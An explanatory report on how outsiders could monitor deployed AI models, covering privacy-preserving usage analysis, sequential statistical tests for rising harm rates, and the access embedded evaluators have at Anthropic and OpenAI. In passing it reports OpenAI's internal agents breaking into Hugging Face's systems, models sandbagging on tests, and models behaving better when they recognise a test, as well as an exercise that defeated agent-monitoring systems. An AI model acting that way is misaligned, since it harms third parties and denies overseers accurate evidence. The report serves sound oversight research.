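AI companies already have ways to study conversations in bulk without employees reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's. An AI model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details. The system drops groups with too few users, and a further automated check looks for private information. Anthropic's analysts can then see, for example, that many people want help with tax returns, without seeing whose returns they are.

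Newer work varies this approach. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had AI classifiers sort users' messages into set categories, so the researchers saw the labels but not the messages. In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues proposed a Clio-like system with differential privacy, which adds random noise to put a mathematical limit on how far any one user's data can alter the results.

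These protections make rare harms harder to see. If a system hides every group below a certain size, it may hide a dozen people trying to build a weapon. Random noise has little effect on a count of 50,000 but can obscure a count of five. A monitor would need separate, targeted counts of serious harms, defined beforehand.

An outsider could verify some of a company's summaries. The easiest check is to run the company's labeling software on public conversations and compare its labels with those of human readers, as Chatterji and colleagues did with WildChat. This would show whether the labels are accurate, but not whether the company had included all its traffic. To check for missing traffic, a monitor could compare the number of conversations in the analysis with billing or server records. It could also plant conversations through ordinary accounts and see whether they appeared in the totals,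 although it would need to plant many for the group to be large enough to show up.

The most convincing check would be for the monitor to choose a random sample of the original conversations and have its own staff read them in confidence. This would give up some privacy, but without this check the summaries would be the company's account of its own product, even if the monitor had written the software. Sentinel's centre also depends on what its partners send back, but it has many partners, so a strange result from one would stand out. An AI monitor would often have only one partner, with no others to compare it against.

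### A worked example: has the rate of harm doubled?

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations with a model contains a harmful output, and a monitor wants to know whether that rate has doubled since the last update. If it checked the data every week with an ordinary significance test, it would run into the problem of repeated looks that trials solve with stopping boundaries. The sequential probability ratio test, which industry uses to watch for faults in a process, allows for continuous checking. After n conversations, k of them harmful, the monitor calculates a score:

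score = k ln(p1/p0) − n(p1 − p0)

Here p0 is the old rate, 0.0001, p1 is the doubled rate, 0.0002, and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the Poisson form of the test, which suits counts of rare events. Every harmful conversation raises the score by ln 2, or about 0.69, and every conversation checked lowers it by 0.0001. Checking 10,000 conversations therefore subtracts 1 in total, while the harmful ones add an average of 0.69 at the old rate, so the score drifts down, or 1.39 at the doubled rate, so it drifts up.

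The monitor then chooses what chance of error to accept, for example a 1% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling. With those choices, it raises the alarm when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01), about 4.5, gives the all-clear when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.99), about −2.3, and keeps checking while the score is between the two.

| Conversations checked | Harmful ones expected at the old rate | Expected if the rate has doubled | All-clear at or below | Alarm at or above |
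|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 21 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 36 |

If the rate has doubled, the test takes about 99,000 conversations on average, of which about 20 are harmful. (This is the average final score, 3.82, divided by the average increase per conversation, 0.0000386.) The 99,000 figure is slightly low because the score rises in jumps and tends to overshoot the threshold. If the rate has not changed, the test takes about 72,000 conversations on average.

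A service with hundreds of millions of users can easily supply 99,000 conversations, but deciding which ones are harmful is harder. The monitor would use an automated classifier rather than have people read them all. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will produce about 100 false flags alongside the 20 real cases. People can then read the roughly 120 flagged conversations and discard the mistakes.

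If nobody reads the flagged conversations, the test becomes much weaker. A doubling of harm would raise flags only from about 11 to 12 per 10,000 conversations, and the monitor would need about 870,000 conversations to detect the change with the same error rates. If the classifier's false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, perhaps because the new model wrote in a different style, the extra flags would look the same as a doubling of harm. The stroke study had a similar problem with diagnosis codes, and its researchers also had to read the records.

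Missed cases are harder to deal with. A classifier that caught only half the harmful conversations would double the number the monitor had to check. To measure how many it missed, people would have to read conversations it had not flagged, and only about 1 in 20,000 of those would be harmful at the old rate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies this shortage of correct labels as a central obstacle even for medical AI that makes simple predictions. It also cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

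A test for a doubling can also miss smaller increases, as the Datalink's analysts discovered by accident. They had tested a new childhood vaccine for both a doubling of risk and a 20% increase, and Davis recalls that the two tests gave opposite results. Each test compares only two possibilities. If the true increase is 20%, the data fit "no change" better than "doubled", so a test for doubling will tend to find no increase. In the AI example, this would happen with any increase below about 44%.

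Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this with a method called MaxSPRT. It replaces the fixed doubling with whatever increase best fits the data so far. When the number of harmful conversations is above the np0 expected at the old rate, the score is:

score = k ln(k/np0) − (k − np0)

The MaxSPRT score is zero unless the monitor finds more harmful outputs than expected. Suppose it finds 120 in a million conversations, where it expected 100. The test for a doubling would have a score of −17, far past the point where it would stop and report no problem. MaxSPRT would give 1.9, which is too low for an alarm but would keep rising if the excess continued. Analysts need to choose only the acceptable risk of a false alarm and the maximum length of surveillance, which together determine the alarm threshold. They should plan for a long wait, since small increases take a lot of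 data to detect.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

All these calculations assume that the monitor knows the old rate and that only the model has changed. Surveillance systems usually need an assumption like this because, unlike randomised trials, they have no untreated group, and the assumption can be wrong. When the Datalink's analysts tested their method on historical data, a newer whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the old one, although earlier studies had found the opposite. Davis explains that health plans had been getting better at recording seizures over the same years. Once the analysts adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine looked safer.

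AI companies could avoid this problem more easily than drug regulators can. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, which amounts to a randomised trial. Any trend that affects both groups cancels out. The monitor would need more data because it would have to estimate the rate for each version. Detecting a doubling with the same error rates as before would take about 450,000 conversations, split evenly between the versions. A staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first, can serve the same purpose if the company picks those users at random. If it starts with paying customers or volunteers, the groups will differ from the outset. The comparison lasts only until everyone has the new version, so the monitor would need an agreement to keep some users on the old one for long enough.

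Frequent updates also force the monitor to start again with each version. This is manageable for a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 10 million, the test would need about 99 million conversations, and the same classifier would produce 99,000 false flags for about 20 real cases. Tracking 50 harms with separate tests, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, would also create about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per version. Sentinel's broad searches for unexpected side effects have produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation.

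Some AI users try to make a model more dangerous, which people taking a drug don't normally do. They share ways of getting round its safeguards, and move to another product if one starts refusing them. A rise in harmful outputs could therefore mean that the model has become more compliant, or only that more people are asking for harmful things. Dolin and colleagues make a related distinction for medical AI, between a change in the patients a model is used on and a change in how well its predictions fit them. An AI monitor could handle this by counting harmful requests as well as harmful answers. It should also count users, because the formula assumes that cases are independent. Twenty harmful conversations from one person are much weaker evidence of a general change than twenty from different people.

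Measuring a rate can't give useful warning of a catastrophe. If one conversation in a billion helped somebody make a dangerous pathogen, a test for a doubling of that rate would need about ten billion conversations and, on average, 20 such cases. The monitor would instead have to investigate the causes of individual incidents and near misses, as air accident investigators do. It would also need some idea of what to look for, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

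Unlike drugs, AI models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This is a good reason to count harm in real conversations, where the monitor doesn't have to disguise a test. But the conversations a monitor plants to check a company's figures are tests, and a model that recognised them might behave better than it does with real users. The monitor could make them more realistic by reusing real requests with the personal details removed, but it would need access to the original conversations.

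## What access do outside evaluators of frontier AI have today?

Outside evaluators can see much more of some AI companies than they could a year ago, but very little of what they see concerns how the public uses the models. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. By December, Anthropic had given one team roughly that access, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four organisations. The companies could still decide whom to admit and what to show them.

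### The ladder of access

The most basic form of access is the public interface. Anyone with an account can question a released model and publish the answers without the company's approval, but they see only what a customer sees. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and public products.

At the next level of access, a company lets evaluators test a model before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. Evaluators can also get access that customers never do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some testers models without the usual safeguards, and letting others read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately doing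 badly on a test.

In return, OpenAI controlled publication. Its contracts, excerpts of which it released in November 2025, required testers to get written approval before publishing and treated anything they discovered with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all its testers regardless of their findings, though some declined payment.

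Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, including the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

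The third level of access is to non-public documents, which let evaluators check the reasoning behind a safety claim. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments on how dangerous a modified version could become. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiments, but the reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the final procedure.

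A larger exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, combined documents with testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them could veto the public report, but they could remove their own non-public information. Until it approved the use of its information, a company could also withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

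Embedded evaluators, who typically work in the company's offices, have the most access. Charnock and colleagues compare the access they should have to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior researchers working on model behavior. The main advantage of embedding is that evaluators can follow up on surprises. For example, they may hear about a document that an outsider wouldn't know to request.

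### How much an evaluator must take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels depend on how much the auditors see and how much they take the company's word for.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
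| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on company statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust across the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A clinical trial's monitoring board is partly protected against deception because hundreds of hospitals may record the patients' illnesses and deaths. A company would struggle to falsify the overall result, although it can still keep quiet about a faulty device, as happened in the ROCKET AF trial. An AI company, by contrast, produces most of the relevant records itself, so even an evaluator working at a company computer has to trust that the logs are complete.

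### The first two embedded assessments

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026, after an employee there suggested it. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which suggests the company's own checks had gaps. But the assessment covered only a subset of the monitoring systems, so it couldn't establish whether the rest worked.

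The second followed the security incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another independent research group. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, instead of the two originally planned. A forum discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes the report as saying that OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data.

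OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

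The team still published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. METR stated that, apart from omissions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The restriction on dates probably limited the report more than the redactions did, because readers had to rely mainly on OpenAI for what happened before and after that week, including how OpenAI responded.

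### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow now

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

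Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The working conditions may be similar, but Anthropic admits METR by choice, whereas a bank cannot refuse its examiners.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

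OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. The details below come from that announcement and from publications by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's announcement.

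| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | A model's internals during training, to find and fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
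| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring systems, is planned |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

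These agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more information, though Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Contact with employees is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. An employee worried about a safety problem may well hesitate to raise it if the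 company will know about the conversation.

OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees the company had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept it, but welcomed the company's choice of assessors and its decision to invite them voluntarily. Both points are fair, since the four assessors have less access than METR has at Anthropic but considerably more than OpenAI's testers normally had a year earlier.

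### Who controls what the public learns

In November 2025, OpenAI's outside testers needed permission to publish. By late 2026, disputes were mostly about redaction, which is an improvement because evaluators can at least announce an unwelcome conclusion.

OpenAI can see Transluce's report before publication and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

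Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important in an interview, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the employee said.

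*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a harm already affecting users, who might want to stop using the product until the problem is fixed.

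Anthropic's terms look more generous. As Сизов quotes them, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's next report on Anthropic was much less open than those terms suggest. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, a far broader power, perhaps because a separate agreement covered the work. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster.

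This may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means readers can't check METR's judgement. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have read it differently. Boards that monitor clinical trials also give advice without showing their evidence, sometimes in a single sentence. But the FDA can later ask for the data behind a board's decision, and the results normally appear when the trial ends. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable right to see what METR saw.

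### What evaluators and researchers are asking for

Several groups have tried to set common terms, so that each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate from scratch. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
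2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
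5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories cite the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to define such conditions. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can judge how much freedom Transluce had. A standard like this makes weak terms easier to spot, but it can't force a company to offer better ones.

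Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, go further on timing and recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. Evaluators would also get any other information they requested unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing.

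Where continuous access isn't yet possible, the paper accepts periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap, with further visits after serious incidents. By that standard, the Apollo and Transluce pilots, at four months and six weeks respectively, are only a start. The paper also acknowledges that embedded visitors may come across trade secrets by accident and that they take up employees' time. It suggests supervising visitors, limiting what they can take off the premises and making them wait before they join a competitor.

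### What is voluntary and what the law requires

The embedded assessments and the White House accord are both voluntary. Stan reports that the signatories have also agreed to form their internal safety teams and announce timetables for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, the deadline for hiring auditors. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

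The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it had the standards the auditor was supposed to check.

US state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois. The California law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, a much weaker duty than having to give them access.

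Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, goes further by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The audit covers the law's requirements for the company's own safety framework, so its value will depend partly on how demanding that framework is. An annual check of procedures is also very different from monitoring how a model affects its users.

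The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Much of complying is paperwork. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the document California requires and the public summary the European code calls for.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, another European law, offers a closer precedent for a university monitor. It lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. Academics can therefore get records of a live service without relying on the company's goodwill. But Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated, which need at least 45 million monthly users in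 the EU. It applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot or a search function within it.

### How this compares with a closed report

| Question | A monitoring board's closed report | Embedded evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Harms and benefits to every patient so far | Mainly models in training, internal agents and the company's own tests |
| Is there a comparison group? | Yes, patients on placebo or another treatment | Usually not |
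| Who holds the underlying records? | Hospitals and the organisation running the trial | The AI company |
| Can the company see the results first? | No | It usually reviews the report before publication |
| Who decides when to look? | The charter sets a schedule, and the board can meet sooner | The company and the evaluator agree on it |
| Can the outsiders publish? | Rarely, while the trial is running | Yes, after redaction |

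Embedded evaluators such as METR can make their concerns public, while a board that worries about a drug normally has to tell the sponsor in private and hope it acts. Embedded evaluators can also investigate how a company works, which is outside a board's job. But they lack the board's most useful document, a regular count of who has been harmed, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

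### How much of it concerns deployment?

So far, very little of the access given to outside evaluators covers how customers use deployed models. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes its first assessments as covering models "during training and internal use". Transluce will publish only about released models, but the transcripts it can read come from training and evaluation runs, not from customers' conversations. Both of the earlier embedded assessments concerned agents inside the companies. METR's broader remit at Anthropic includes incidents and safety practices, so it could cover harm to users, but neither METR nor Anthropic has announced regular access to usage data.

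The companies are only partly responsible for this, because many evaluators have asked first for access to models inside AI companies before public release, when they think the gravest risks arise. Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that would also cover harms such as addiction and self-harm, and would use automated monitoring to track changes in a model's behavior.

Privacy is the other reason. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want evaluators to have the access of a senior employee, except to customers' sensitive data, which includes much of what a monitor of deployment would need. The exception is reasonable if the alternative is letting outsiders browse people's chats, but it need not rule out Sentinel's method, which gives the monitor only totals. Current agreements cover other things, so a university that wanted such totals from an AI company would have to negotiate without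 an established model.

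## What can a university offer that other monitors cannot?

Universities have experts in almost every subject, many of them in secure jobs, and some also run hospitals whose records could help connect AI use with harm to people. Universities are less suited to the daily work of monitoring, which needs permanent staff, quick decisions and some secrecy. The closest existing example is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Governor Kathy Hochul launched at Binghamton University on 10 November 2026. So far it is a research and testing centre, and the state has not announced that it will have any power over deployed models.

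### The New York centre

The centre is more a network than a laboratory in Binghamton. More than 80 scientists will take part from their own institutions around the state, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Its two interim directors come from private universities. Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia's executive vice president for research. The state plans to recruit more researchers nationally, in fields including hardware security, biosecurity and the behaviour of AI systems that act on their own.

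Its computing will come from Empire AI, a $500 million programme that gives New York's universities a shared AI computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The state committed $275 million in 2024 (*New York launches Empire AI consortium*, 2024). Under the original plan, Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute would each add $25 million (StateScoop, *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*). The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, gave $25 million for the City University of New York's part (SUNY, 2024).

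Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, is another private backer of Empire AI and chairs Empire AI's board. He led the donors who gave $30 million to found the centre, and the state university system added $25 million for research capital, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The announcement names no AI developer as a donor, but it doesn't identify the rest of Secunda's group. A body that will test AI companies should publish a full list of its donors.

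The centre's funding is modest. Spread over five years, the $30 million gift would come to $75,000 a year for each of 80 scientists, though the state has also promised operating support and the scientists' own universities will presumably keep paying most of their salaries. By comparison, Oxford received more than three times the centre's founding money from one drug company for a single kidney trial.

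The centre is meant to evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models, develop tools and standards for measuring them, and give policymakers evidence. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reports two examples Morrisett gave of its research: how to stop AI agents escaping from the closed environments where developers test them, and how best to evaluate companies' safeguards. In January, Secunda spoke of explaining how models behave in real-world settings, which could grow into monitoring. But the published plans don't include a regular count of harm to users.

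As of early December 2026, neither the state nor the centre had published anything that gave the centre a right to see AI companies' non-public data or a say over whether a model stays in use. The centre can test public products like any other customer, but it would have to negotiate for anything more.

### Its part in the RAISE Act

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will run it. The office was still small in September, when it made its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The centre will work with DIGIT at the state's request, and Hell Gate reports that the centre's researchers will assess the safety frameworks that large developers must produce.

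This gives the centre a role, but not privileged access. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill that rewrote the law, requires developers to publish their frameworks on their own websites. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, so the centre's researchers could be reading the same redacted version as everyone else.

The more revealing material goes to DIGIT. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The bill lets DIGIT share these reports and summaries with "other governmental entities" but doesn't mention universities in its reporting rules. Binghamton might qualify as a governmental entity because it belongs to the state. Researchers at Columbia or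 Cornell Tech would have a weaker claim, even though they lead the centre.

Even full access to the incident reports would reveal little about everyday harm. An incident counts as critical only if it is something like a loss of control over a model that injures somebody, or a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. If a chatbot gave slightly worse medical advice after an update, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

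The state's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report or that make misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. These penalties for poor disclosure do not include the power to withdraw a model. An early version of the bill would have given the centre an obvious opening by requiring large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

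The centre's role could still grow. The Department of Financial Services can consider extra reporting requirements, and Hochul has promised proposals to expand the law, as News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports.

### Testing stations for facts

A different proposal would need no access to company data. In *Toward University AI Testing Stations*, Hollis Robbins (2026) proposes that universities test whether models get their facts right and publish every result, including the failures. She thinks calls for independent oversight have concentrated on safety and neglected reliability.

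Robbins's model is the agricultural experiment station. In the nineteenth century, American farmers bought fertiliser with deceptive labels, and state legislatures paid university stations to find out what was in it. Congress extended the idea in 1887 with the Hatch Act, which funded a station at a university in every state. Robbins stresses that the government was buying tests and reports, not supporting universities in general.

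Scholars at an AI station would test models in their own fields. A cancer specialist would check answers about cancer treatment. Robbins argues that specialists are needed because a model tends to be more accurate about facts that appear often in its training text, so thousands of older pages may outweigh a new study. AI companies already pay experts to grade answers, but they keep the grades private. She thinks companies with accurate models would support the stations because buyers could then tell which models are accurate.

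Universities are well suited to testing deployed models because they have specialists in almost every subject on staff. They could also start soon, since a tester needs only a customer's account. However, a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, the version and even the person asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments by Transluce in which models behaved differently depending on who they inferred was asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they identified as employees of AI labs. University testers would therefore do well to use ordinary accounts that don't reveal who they are.

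A station would also have to keep some of its questions secret, or companies could train their next models on them. A score on questions chosen by professors doesn't measure how often the public gets a wrong answer, or what happens to people who act on one. The station could learn how common wrong answers are by sampling real conversations, but then it would need data from the companies after all.

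### Four possible hosts

Universities are competing for this work with non-profit evaluators, commercial auditors and government institutes. Each has a different weakness.

| | University | Non-profit evaluator | Commercial auditor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good if AI companies don't fund it | Good on money, weaker on personal ties | The client pays | Good towards companies, poor towards politicians |
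| Expertise | Very broad, but few people who have built frontier models | Deep on dangerous abilities and misbehaviour | Deep on records and internal controls | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Speed | Slow to hire and sign contracts | Can start within days or weeks | Quick once hired | Slow to hire |
| Security | Open campuses, shared computers | Varies | Routine part of the business | Can handle classified material |
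| Pay | Well below AI companies | As high as donors allow | Competitive | Well below AI companies |
| Computing | Shared academic centres | Bought, or lent by companies | Mostly the client's | Depends on the budget |
| Staying power | The university lasts, but grants end | Depends on donors | Lasts while clients pay | Depends on law and politics |

A non-profit can move quickly. METR's report on OpenAI's July security incident came out before the end of August, whereas New York announced its centre in January and launched it in November with interim directors.

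But METR has had to defend its independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose members consider AI a catastrophic danger. The critics also point to ties with AI companies. One lead investigator of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

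METR replied that it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The first point is strong, since drug companies pay the members of most trial monitoring boards. The second is weaker because outsiders can't tell when talks about the appointment began. Neither reply deals with the complaint about effective altruism, which is about beliefs. That complaint isn't evidence that METR got anything wrong, but the FDA advises against putting people with known strong views about a treatment on a monitoring board. A similar rule for AI would exclude committed optimists as well as committed pessimists.

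A university could meet such a rule more easily. Its AI safety researchers may have the same friends and opinions as METR's staff, but it also employs statisticians, doctors and economists who have no stake in the argument. They would need help from people who know how AI companies work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Former company employees are the obvious candidates, so the hire that METR's critics objected to probably also made it better at its job.

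Universities and non-profits also overlap. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, but the lab is a separate non-profit. Academics may find it easier to do this kind of work outside the university than to change how the university operates.

Commercial auditors have an established profession with rules on competence and conflicts of interest, which the other monitors mostly lack. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may audit an AI company or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, outside checks on quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules like these would probably bring it customers and might shut out a university or a small non-profit.

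Desai's criticism of the accord is still correct, and she is right that a firm shouldn't audit safeguards it helped to design. But commercial audits mostly check whether a company's controls work, and few count harm to users. She praises a new service, from the US accountants' professional body and a partner, that retests AI agents every quarter. That is frequent for an audit, but a company can update a model several times between tests.

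Government institutes can handle state secrets and may have legal powers, but their weakness became clear in November. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, described how officials at CAISSI, the US federal centre for AI safety, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, even though the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. An informal request can be hard to refuse and leaves little for outsiders to inspect. According to Curi, the White House would also prefer the industry to police itself, so the first people to hear that self-policing had failed would not welcome the finding.

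Binghamton is also exposed to politics. It is a state university, and Hochul used the centre's launch to attack the Trump administration's record on AI. The centre already includes both public and private universities, which gives some protection because no single politician employs all the researchers.

### How far tenure protects a monitor

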